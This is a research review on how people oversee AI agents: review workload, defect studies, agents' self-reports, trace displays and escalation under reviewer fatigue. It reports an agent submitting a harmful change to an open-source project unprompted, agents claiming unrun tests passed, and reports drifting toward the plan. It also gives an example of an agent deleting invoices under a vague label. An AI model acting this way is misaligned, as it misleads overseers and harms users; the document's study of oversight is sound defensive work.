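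Workload explains a decline in both groups better than habituation to agents does. But some of the changes counted as human may have involved AI that left no trace. Comments per line also fall if changes get longer and reviewers make the same number of comments on each, and the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code than in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues did not follow individual reviewers, so the people doing the reviews may have changed.

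### Twice the output and no more reversals

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labeled about 90% of its changes as AI-authored.

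The total number of changes tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company made up the difference mostly with software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes the company made in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 it was making about 310 changes for each of those 100, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review. People commented on more changes than before, roughly 65 instead of 39, but on a smaller share of the total.

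The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments each month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time for careful review would produce this pattern even without habituation. Once He and colleagues adjusted for size, AI-authored changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments. The volume of work therefore explains the growing share of approvals without comment better than carelessness about AI code does.

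The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. If reviewers had begun to miss many more serious faults, that share should have risen, because developers would probably have quickly reversed a change that broke the product. The fall is therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The reversal rate is much weaker evidence about less obvious faults. Before developers reverse a change, somebody has to notice the fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change rather than repair it. If 2% of changes are faulty and developers reverse half of those, the reversal rate is 1%. It is also 1% if 4% are faulty and developers reverse a quarter. AI could lower the share of faulty changes that developers reverse by making faults easier to repair. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and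 colleagues can't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

The researchers checked whether authors tended to open a bug fix within one or two weeks of merging an AI-authored change. Authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But the researchers knew only that the two changes were in the same project, not whether they touched the same file.

Some faults also take longer than two weeks to appear. He and colleagues say that reversals and early fixes don't capture defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. They also say they can't rule out harm to quality.

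### Tracing faults back to the changes that caused them

Two other studies looked for the faults themselves, using the same public dataset as Yu and colleagues. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched for bug fixes that touched the same file within 30 days of a merged change. People and a language model then judged whether each fix repaired a fault the merged change had introduced. Of the agents' changes, 22.9% had a possible fix but only 4.5% had a confirmed one, so counting every later fix in the same file would have exaggerated the problem fivefold.

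In the period that allowed a comparison, 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of people's needed a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) got a different result in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, which compares 2,275 merged changes by agents with 2,275 by people, all in Python projects. They used software that traces the lines repaired in a bug fix back to the change that introduced them. Agents' changes were no more likely than people's to have introduced a bug, and if anything slightly less likely.

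The studies covered different projects and counted faults differently. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues stopped after 30 days but confirmed each fix, while Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified fixes by words such as "fix" or "fail" in the programmer's description. Both studies could count only faults that somebody repaired. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran code-checking software on 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written, and concluded that merging was not a reliable sign of quality.

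Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also provide the best support for the idea that reviewers' trust is justified. They divided each project's time using agents into quarters, and the share of agents' merged changes that introduced bugs fell between the second and third quarters. If reviewers were approving more then, they may have been right to. But bugs in later changes may have had less time to surface, and they found no matching rise in the share of agents' changes that projects merged.

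Comparing heavily and lightly reviewed changes doesn't show how much review helps. Across all projects, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' changes that later needed a fix had received slightly shorter reviews with fewer comments. Within a project, though, changes with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Difficult changes probably get more discussion and contain more faults.

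A better test of Yu and colleagues' explanation would be to follow the same reviewers and count the faults in the changes they approved. The 400 reviewers gave roughly 1,700 approvals in their early halves and 2,100 in their late halves. If about 4.5% of approved changes later needed a fix, the difference in that rate between the halves would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. The test could therefore detect a large change in missed faults, but not a modest one.

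Later defects are too rare to show how carefully an individual reviewer reads. A reviewer with 17 reviews approves about six changes, and at that fault rate only one such reviewer in four would have approved any that needed a fix. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and showing them their approval rates alongside later defects, but most of these reviewers would see a defect count of zero whether or not they had read carefully.

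### A harmful change that a reviewer refused

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that an agent in one of its tests had submitted a harmful change to a real open-source project without being instructed to. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a human maintainer recognized the danger and rejected the change, and the institute found no resulting harm.

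Success stories are usually a biased sample, because nobody reports a harmful change that everyone missed. This is less of a problem for AISI's account, because its staff searched the records of all 122 runs of the test for similar behavior. But the account still describes only one refusal, which is compatible with almost any hit rate.

The maintainer also had two advantages that many log reviewers lack. This agent had no long record of good work that could make the maintainer complacent, and other people could see the proposed change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student in Texas had warned the maintainer about it.

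AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It does not treat the refusal as proof that human review is enough, and is now restricting internet access in such tests and adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

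## Reading an agent's own account of its work

A programmer who reviews a pull request can see every line the agent changed. Someone who leaves an agent running in the background usually starts from the agent's message about its own work, and may never open anything else. In that case, however carefully they read the message, what they can notice depends on what the agent put in it.

### Agents that keep working between conversations

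OpenAI launched dots, a product of this kind, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents". Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide could use them. In one example from that post, which resembles the invented shop, a dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

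According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what a dot can do on its own and review its work, and they can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists Custom Rules and a separate check before a dot acts. Keverenge explains that a Custom Rule can block an action or require approval for it, and that a screen called Activity View lets the user watch and redirect work in progress. The research a dot does on its own initiative uses read-only tools, and users have to do some sensitive jobs themselves, such as changing a password. Workspace agents are a separate product that teams share, and a company's administrators can see what these agents have been doing (OpenAI, 2026).

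These settings let users open a record and stop some actions in advance. They can't show how often users open the record, or how much users would know about the dot's actions if they read only its messages. The best evidence on the second question comes from coding agents, because some developers have published complete records of their sessions.

### Omission and recoverability

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their action logs, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects. Claude Code ran 83% of the sessions, and the logs contained 355,942 actions.

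Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that nothing in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions the report refers to ÷ actions in the log)

Suppose an agent reads six files, edits two and runs the tests twice. It then reports, "I fixed the date bug in checkout.py, and all tests pass." The first claim refers to one of the edits and the second to one of the test runs. The report omits the other eight of the ten actions, an omission rate of 80%.

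The second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. The researchers gave a language model each report and asked it to list the actions the text implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. They told it not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken. They then scored the list against the log with a standard measure called F1:

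F1 = 2 × correct items ÷ (items listed + actions in the log)

In the example, the model would list one edit and one command. Both are correct, so F1 is 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33.

On average, the reports omitted 90.6% of actions, mentioning about one in eleven. The median F1 score was 0.14 and the average was 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

Both results depend heavily on the lengths of the session and the report. The median session had 59 actions and the median report four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. At those lengths, omission is at least 93%, however well the agent chooses its claims. An accurate claim to have updated 39 files would still count as a reference to only one action. Recoverability is also limited by length, since a list of four correct actions scores only 0.13 against a log of 59. The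 researchers rejected a formula of the same form for another measure in the paper because its maximum was so low.

If everything on the model's list was correct, an F1 of 0.20 means the list covered about 11% of the actions in the log, not a fifth. Even a correct item gives only the type of action, so a reader might learn that the agent ran a command but not that the command deleted a folder. But the test included no human readers, and it may understate what people can work out. The researchers told the model not to make inferences that a developer would make, such as that the agent read some files before editing them.

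Readers can't tell which reports to distrust by how much each one leaves out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise omission as unrelated to whether people later had to correct the agent's work, although their analysis did find a small difference. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, the share of actions left out was 1.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 2.5. That is about one extra action in a session of 59.

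### When leaving something out is a fault

A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, so nobody would have a reason to read it instead. High omission is therefore not a defect in itself. Suppose the shop's log has 300 entries and the digest mentions four of them. Omission is 98.7%, but the four include the message to the customer, the refund and the deletion, the only actions that changed anything outside the agent's own work. If the measure counted only those three actions, omission would be zero.

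The owner still loses the invoices, which the digest called "old export files". Both ways of counting would miss this, because they check only whether the report mentions an action, not how the report describes it.

A better test would be whether the missing information would have changed what the reader did. The owner doesn't need to know that the agent read the refund policy at 02:00, but a list of the deleted files might have led the owner to look for a backup. Researchers could measure this by giving some people the report and others the full log, then comparing how many planted problems each group caught.

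Counting only the actions that are hard to undo would be an easier improvement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched the logs for commands such as those that delete whole folders or overwrite a project's history, and found 1,148, about one in 310 actions. They don't report how many of these the agents mentioned afterwards. That figure would matter more to someone relying on a digest than the overall 90.6%, which could consist mostly of file reads and searches.

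### Reports that follow the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether an agent's report drifts toward that plan when the agent has done something else. They coded each plan, log and report as a sequence of actions, using the same six action types. They measured divergence as the share of planned actions that were missing from the log or appeared out of order.

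Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice, but never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps happened in order, so divergence is one-third. The agent then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps match the plan, but only one matches the log. The researchers subtract the share that matches the log (50%) from the share that matches the plan (100%) and call the result, 0.5, the repair index. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

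Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the reports did not generally favor the plan. The median repair index was zero, and 39% of sessions had a positive index, which means the report resembled the plan more than the log. But the index rose as the log diverged from the plan (correlation 0.55), and in the sessions that diverged most, most reports resembled the plan more than the log.

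Some of that correlation comes from how the researchers defined the two measures. When divergence is zero, the whole plan appears in the log in the right order, so any sequence that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log. The repair index then can't be positive, whatever the agent writes. As divergence grows, positive values become possible. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, but this doesn't remove the effect of the definitions. They could estimate the size of that effect by swapping reports between sessions at random and checking how much of the correlation remained. The index doesn't have to be positive at high divergence, though, so some real drift seems likely.

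A language model also had to extract the plans from the agents' text, and it made some errors. The researchers checked 171 of the extracted steps by hand and found that the agents had not stated 33 of them. The extraction still met the standard the researchers had set in advance.

Departing from a plan is often sensible, for example when an agent finds the fault in a different file than it expected. Developers were no more likely to correct the code from sessions with high divergence. A report that drifts from what the agent did is a problem mainly for a reader who remembers the plan. A user who approved a plan in the evening and finds a matching report in the morning has little reason to open the log, even if the agent did something different overnight.

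### A check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count the times an agent claimed an action that never happened. Simple rules, such as looking for a file name, matched about 45% of claims to the log. For most of the others, a language model judged whether the log supported the claim.

The researchers then checked 99 of the model's judgements by hand:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
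|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The person and the model agreed on 56% of the claims, compared with about 45% expected by chance. In most disagreements, the model credited the agent with something the person couldn't find in the log. The full analysis had counted 35% of all claims as unsupported, but the researchers draw no conclusion from that figure.

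The failed check is informative because a company might well ask a model to compare each digest with the log. If the person's judgements were right, this model caught 26 of 63 unsupported claims (41%) and wrongly flagged 7 of 36 supported ones (19%). Those rates are rough, since the researchers chose the sample to cover the model's different verdicts. They also used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, and a stronger one might do much better. Anyone who relies on such a checker could test it the same way, by having a person judge about a hundred claims.

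The unsupported claims in the sample were mostly about results. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log ended before it did so. An unsupported claim can still be true, since code may pass tests that the agent never ran, but the report gives the reader no additional reason to believe it.

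Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the software could mark any claimed result that no action in the log would have verified. About a third of all claims were about results, so a typical report has one or two. A busy reader could check that many and would know what to look for, such as a test run in the log when the agent claims that tests passed. This would not help with "I cleared out old export files" in the shop's digest, because that claim describes an action and the log fully supports it.

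### Following every step

A reader who distrusts the report can turn to the trace, the step-by-step display of what the agent did and why. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined how well this works in three studies, each with only 12 participants. They used Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent whose wrong order and wrong ticket prices some of their participants missed.

In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once for up to an hour. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten at collecting recipes and ten of twelve at comparing ticket prices, or 16 of 31 overall. Many errors therefore remained even though the participants had a detailed trace with screenshots and already knew how such agents work. The overall figure is not a miss rate,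 because it leaves out mistakes that people noticed and fixed along the way.

Most of the wrong recipe lists came about because the agent had not scrolled down to a section of relevant recipes, although the section's heading was visible on the screen. A trace lists the pages an agent opened, so a reader can follow every entry and find nothing wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore suggest that displays also show sources the agent didn't look into and information it searched for but didn't find.

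The recipe task also showed how hard it can be to say what counts as a miss. One participant noticed an error and decided it was acceptable. Others changed their minds about what they wanted as the agent worked. A planted test item avoids this difficulty only if everyone would agree the item is a problem.

Eight of the 12 participants said they would like to leave the agent running while they did other things and review its work later, much as a dot's user might. The trace was least useful to them when they came back to it. Many found its text long and repetitive, and one said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back".

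An agent's reasoning might explain choices that its list of actions doesn't, but there is often little reasoning to read. Only 11% of the coding sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data contained recorded reasoning, and the median passage was 40 characters long. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

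### Displays that shorten the search

The second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues replaced the trace with shorter summaries. Participants saw a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. The third study used a new interface, based on lessons from the first two, that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed.

| Display | Finding errors | Other results |
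|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the process | Lowest rate of the three summaries | Least preferred |
| Summary built around citations | In between | In between |
| Summary built around the task's specification | Highest rate of the three summaries | Most preferred |
| New interface | Faster, with no meaningful gain in accuracy | More confidence in the agent when people missed an error |

The flowchart may have done poorly because it shows the agent's process at its most reasonable. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by saying that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can choose the right website, open the right page and still copy the wrong price. Removing the steps altogether would not have solved the problem, because participants also felt lost when a display showed them too little of the process.

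A difference of four people on one side could easily have changed the ranking of the summaries, so the ranking is better evidence for what to test next than for which summary a company should adopt.

With the new interface, people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster. Their accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations higher, but an estimate from 12 people could easily be off by half a standard deviation, so the study can't rule out either a useful gain or a loss in accuracy. When people missed an error, their confidence was 0.85 standard deviations higher. That is a large effect, but it is based on even less data because it comes only from those cases.

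Faster checking still helps if people miss no more problems than before. A reviewer who needs half as long for each task can check twice as many, and may catch more problems in total even while catching the same share of them. The higher confidence could cancel that benefit. Someone who feels sure the agent was right won't ask a colleague to look, and may check less the next day.

In Hossain and colleagues' test of approval prompts, by comparison, adding facts had a clearer benefit than rearranging them. The two experiments used different tasks, but both fit the idea that rearranging facts mainly saves time, and that people need additional facts to notice problems they would otherwise miss.

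Other tools link each claim in an agent's report to the log entry behind it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe several, including one that records the link as the agent writes. If the shop's digest worked this way, the owner could click on "I cleared out old export files" and see the folder's name and the number of files in a few seconds, without searching through 300 entries. But the owner has to suspect the claim before clicking on it, and then remember what the folder held. If the display listed the file names beside the claim, the owner would have less to remember.

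Links could also mislead readers, who may assume that somebody has already checked a linked claim, much as radiologists may have assumed that areas without a software mark were safe. Researchers studying such a tool should therefore plant some claims whose links lead to entries that don't support them, and measure how many people notice. Measuring only how quickly people found the right entry would show that the tool was convenient, but not that it helped anyone detect a problem.

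### The same reader, weeks later

The evidence about agents' own reports covers short periods. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed the reports' text without testing it on readers. They also cite a study of four software engineers whose engagement with a coding assistant declined during a task. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study each took part for an hour. Neither these results nor the displays above show whether someone who reads a digest carefully in the first week still does so in the twelfth. A display that works well at first may be especially prone to habituation, because a digest in a fixed template recreates the conditions under which people habituated to security warnings.

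A twelve-week study of readers would be practical. Fifty people could each receive a daily digest of 200 lines, with researchers planting one problem a week in each person's digest. Real and planted problems together would then make up about one line in 1,100, which is still rare. The first four weeks and the last four would each provide 200 planted problems. If the share that readers caught fell from 70% to 60%, the margin of error on that difference would be about nine points, so the study could just detect the decline across the group. Researchers would learn little about any one reader, who would see only four planted problems in each period.

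The researchers would also need to record whether people opened the digest, how long they spent on it and whether they followed any line back to the log. If people stop opening the digest, it may need to be shorter or less frequent. If they open it every day but still miss the planted problems, each line may need more facts.

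## Deciding which agent actions a person should see

Even a clear digest takes time to read, and agents can take more actions in a day than one person can check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as an inequality. If *V* outputs need review, each takes *L* minutes to review properly and the reviewers have *C* minutes in total, they can review everything properly only if:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

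Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day, and its reviewer needs 40 seconds to judge one properly. Judging them all would take about 11 hours. If the reviewer has only 20 minutes, they can judge 30 actions properly or glance at all 1,000 for just over a second each.

People seem to become more lenient when they have less time per item. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after certain promotions. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

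*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A company that doesn't want to do any of these has to choose which actions the reviewer sees.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) proposes treating a reviewer's attention as a budget that every request for approval draws on. Turan compares two guards, programs that decide whether an agent's action needs approval. One asks the reviewer about five actions a day and the other about 500. The second guard's reviewer may be approving everything out of habit by the time a dangerous action arrives, even though that guard looks safer.

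Turan's guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Simple rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the rest. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the guard escalates the others to a person. To choose the threshold, Turan labeled 125 coding-agent actions by hand and gave each possible outcome a cost:

| Turan's label | Number of actions | Cost if the action goes ahead | Cost if the guard escalates it |
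|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

Turan then calculated the average loss at each threshold, at first assuming that the reviewer never makes a mistake. The loss was lowest when the guard escalated almost everything. The guard could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly every safe one too.

That result depends on the mix of actions as well as the quality of the guard. Two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous because Turan chose hard cases. With these costs, letting every action go ahead costs 14.5 per action, and escalating every action costs 0.58. If one action in 1,000 should be blocked and the rest are safe, letting everything go ahead becomes the better choice, costing 0.05 per action compared with 1 for escalating everything. The guard should then escalate an action only if the chance that it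 is bad exceeds 2%, since 2% of 50 is 1.

In a second analysis, Turan replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The reviewer's hit rate *r* depends on the number of actions already reviewed, *l*, and on a capacity, *C*:

*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The hit rate falls to 60% after 45 reviews and to its minimum of 20% after 65. Turan again tried every threshold, this time counting the dangerous actions that either the guard or the reviewer missed.

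| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At each capacity, escalating every action was worse than escalating about two-thirds of them. Reviewer fatigue also raises the threshold for escalating an action. If a tired reviewer catches only 20% of bad actions, escalating a bad action prevents, on average, a fifth as much harm as it would if the reviewer caught them all. The chance that an action is bad then has to exceed about 10%, instead of 2%, to justify escalating it.

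### What comes from simulation and what from people

All the results about fatigue come from simulation. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the best escalation rate falls below 100% because of that choice. The only human judgments in the study are Turan's own labels. A language model also labeled the actions, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The three agreed only moderately, with the pragmatic reviewer calling 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. This suggests that people might also disagree about what a guard should escalate, but it doesn't show by how much.

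The simulated result also depends on the order of the actions. Even when exhausted, Turan's reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, which is better than letting them all go ahead. Extra requests do harm only when harmless ones arrive before a dangerous one and use up the reviewer's attention. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding more at the end could only increase the number caught, unless a long list made the reviewer rush. The argument for escalating less is therefore stronger for approval prompts, which arrive as the agent works, than for a digest, which software can sort by risk.

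Measurements of real people don't match the curve well. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas Turan's hypothetical reviewer with a capacity of 25 would fall from 100% to 50%. English mammogram readers showed no significant decline over the course of 200 women's mammograms. Turan accepts that it is too optimistic to assume a fresh reviewer is perfect, and proposes a study to fit the curve to real reviewers.

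The idea of allowing for fatigue comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). The paper's software learns which images to classify itself and which to pass to a person, given how many the person has already handled and a limit on the total. It did better than earlier methods that ignored fatigue, but the people were again simulated. In one version, the simulated people's accuracy rose briefly to 95% as they warmed up, then fell toward 50%.

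The simulated people also started each session fresh, to approximate a night's rest. But in Vance and colleagues' experiment on security warnings, a night's rest reversed only about half of the day's decline in how closely people looked. Someone who reviews an agent's actions every day may therefore get worse at it over a week, which neither simulation includes.

Yan's experiment tested selective escalation by having people supervise an agent through a simulated day. For one group, a language model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. The 44 people in this group refused 54% of those seven, compared with 60% among the 34 people who had to decide on all 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who got fewer prompts saved about 22 seconds each but showed no sign of judging the remaining ones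 more carefully. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and bad actions were common in both groups.

A third group, of 35 people, set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the agent was waiting for an answer. When the agent asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Overall, this group blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

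### Reading everything, sampling and ranking

The reviewer with 20 minutes and 1,000 actions could glance at everything, pick 30 actions at random or read the 30 that software ranks as riskiest. If the reviewer sees a share *s* of the actions and has a hit rate *h*, the chance of catching at least one of *b* independent bad actions is:

1 − (1 − *s* × *h*)^*b*

The comparison below assumes one bad action a day. It assumes that the reviewer catches the bad action 60% of the time when judging it properly and 5% of the time when only glancing at it, and that the ranker has a 70% chance of putting it among the top 30. None of these percentages comes from measurements.

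| Method | Chance that the reviewer sees the bad action | Assumed hit rate | Chance of catching it that day | Chance of catching at least one in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 30 at random | 3% | 60% | 1.8% | 42% |
| Glance at all 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 5% | 79% |
| Read the 30 ranked riskiest | 70% | 60% | 42% | Almost 100% |

Random sampling does worst, even though the reviewer reads each sampled action carefully. Glancing at every action does better if a glance has a hit rate above 1.8%. More generally, reading fewer random actions for longer helps only if the hit rate rises faster than the time spent on each action. Here the time per action rises 33-fold, from 1.2 to 40 seconds, but the hit rate rises only 12-fold.

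The 5% figure may not apply to every kind of problem. In a second, a person might notice a payment to an unfamiliar country, but they won't have time to remember that an old exports folder contains invoices. The hit rate for problems that require this kind of recall could be zero.

The 30-day figures also assume that the chance of catching a problem each day is independent of what happened on earlier days. This assumption fails if the agent keeps making the same mistake and the reviewer or the ranker keeps overlooking it for the same reason. Suppose the reviewer always recognizes 60% of the kinds of problem and never recognizes the rest, and the ranker always puts 70% of the kinds near the top and never the rest. The chance of having caught a given recurring problem is then 42% after one day and still 42% after a month. Random sampling would catch a recurring problem within the month 36%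 of the time, so the gap between the two methods shrinks to six percentage points.

It is uncertain whether a ranker for agents' actions would reach 70%. The software in the Swedish mammography trial placed 85% of the detected cancers in its top 7% of mammograms. Anthropic's classifier for coding agents would have been good enough on the company's own tests, but it missed more than half of the unauthorized actions in an independent test. A company would have to test its ranker on its own agents.

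### What the ranker should rank by

The most obvious way to order a review queue is by the chance that each action is bad. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) tested other orders on artificial wrong answers about financial tables and scientific claims. With the same risk scores, a different ranking method changed which wrong answers the reviewer would never see. The test had no human reviewers, so it can't show which order helps people most.

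Review is most useful when a problem is likely, would do serious harm and can still be fixed. Suppose the shop's agent has sent a message and deleted a folder, with a 2% chance that the message was a mistake and a 0.5% chance that the deletion was. The owner can't recall the message but could restore the folder from a backup for another week. If losing the folder would harm the shop much more than sending a clumsy message, the owner should review the deletion first, even though it is less likely to be a mistake.

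A cruder method is to sort actions by type. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud service, recommends letting agents read data freely, having one person approve low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Fixed rules determine the final classification, so deleting folders every night doesn't gradually come to count as low risk. AWS also advises companies to check periodically for signs of reviewer fatigue and adjust the levels, but it offers no data on how well this works.

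Sorting actions by type would have shown the shop owner the deletion of the old export files. But it would also have shown every other deletion, and the owner would still have had to work out which one mattered.

### What a random sample can show

Random sampling is a poor way to catch a rare problem, but it can show how common problems are. If a share *p* of actions is bad, the chance that *n* random actions are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper bound on *p* when a sample contains no bad actions, which is about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Lijo (2026) uses this rule in *Counting the Bandages* to calculate that a company needs 352 AI-written drafts in a row without an error to show that its error rate is below 0.85%.

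The rule assumes the reader catches every error. If the reader has a hit rate of *h*, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *h*). For example, a reader might check 30 random actions a day for 30 days, or 900 in total, and find nothing wrong. A perfect reader could say that at most one action in 300 is bad. For a reader with a 60% hit rate, the bound is one in 180, or between five and six bad actions a day, when the true number in the example is one a day.

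A reader with that hit rate would need 5,000 clean actions, or about five and a half months at 30 a day, to support a claim of no more than one bad action in 1,000. The reader also has to know the hit rate, which requires planted test items. If the company assumes its reader catches every bad action, it will think the agent is safer than the sample shows.

In another experiment, Lijo had an AI model check short briefs against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People may respond less sharply than a model that has explicit instructions about costs.

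Random sampling is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of AI research at AI companies and ask the responsible staff to explain them without help from AI. If staff don't understand a quarter of the pieces, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one that they don't understand. If only one piece in 1,000 had a problem, the chance of finding it would be less than 2%. Bodkin and colleagues recommend using signs of risk to choose audits when failures are rare, while keeping some audits random to track trends.

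### Why a ranked queue needs a random portion

Suppose the reviewer reads only the 30 actions ranked riskiest, catches 60% of the bad ones among them, and finds 12 or 13 problems a month. We would expect that result if the agents took 30 bad actions and the ranker put 70% of them in the queue, or if they took 21 and the ranker put all of them there. The reviewer can't tell which happened from the queue alone, because the nine extra bad actions in the first case are among those nobody read.

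The company could give 25 of the 30 places to the riskiest actions and fill the other five at random from the rest. Suppose an update causes the agents to make a new kind of mistake in 2% of their actions, and the ranker gives them all low scores. A reviewer who reads only the ranked queue will never see one. With five random actions a day, the reviewer has an 84% chance of catching at least one within a month.

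The randomly chosen actions are much less useful for finding rare problems. If the ranker misses nine bad actions a month among the roughly 29,000 it leaves out, a reviewer who checks 150 of those at random has only a 3% chance of catching one. If the reviewer finds nothing bad in the 150, they can conclude only that no more than about 3.3% of the left-out actions are bad. Planted test items are a better check on whether the ranker finds rare problems, as long as somebody thought to plant the right kinds.

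*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) used random samples to correct an automated judge instead of searching for individual problems. The method adjusts the judge's average score across all the agents' runs by how far the judge differs from people on a random sample of those runs. In simulations, having people label a random 12% of runs reduced the average error to about 0.02, compared with 0.19 when relying on 600 labels from earlier calibration runs. An error of 0.02, or two percentage points, is small enough for comparing agents that succeed 60% and 80% of the time, but it is 20 times the rate of bad actions when a reviewer is looking for one in 1,000.

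### Monitoring the reviewer

Choosing the right actions won't help if the reviewer stops examining them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight requires, and they list 23 ways to counteract this. They recommend combining them, but their paper is an argued position and reports no experiment. Evidence from people who review agents' work exists for only some of the proposals:

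| Proposal | Evidence from people reviewing AI agents |
|---|---|
| Measure how long reviews take | One session per person, comparing caught and missed defects |
| Plant known errors | Anthropic's test measured a hit rate, but nobody has tested using misses to trigger a break or retraining |
| Track how often reviewers disagree with the agent | Seven months of code reviews, without a count of missed faults |
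| Assign reviewers with relevant expertise | A correlation in one small study |
| Enforce breaks or divide the work into shifts | None known |
| Rotate reviewers between tasks | None known |

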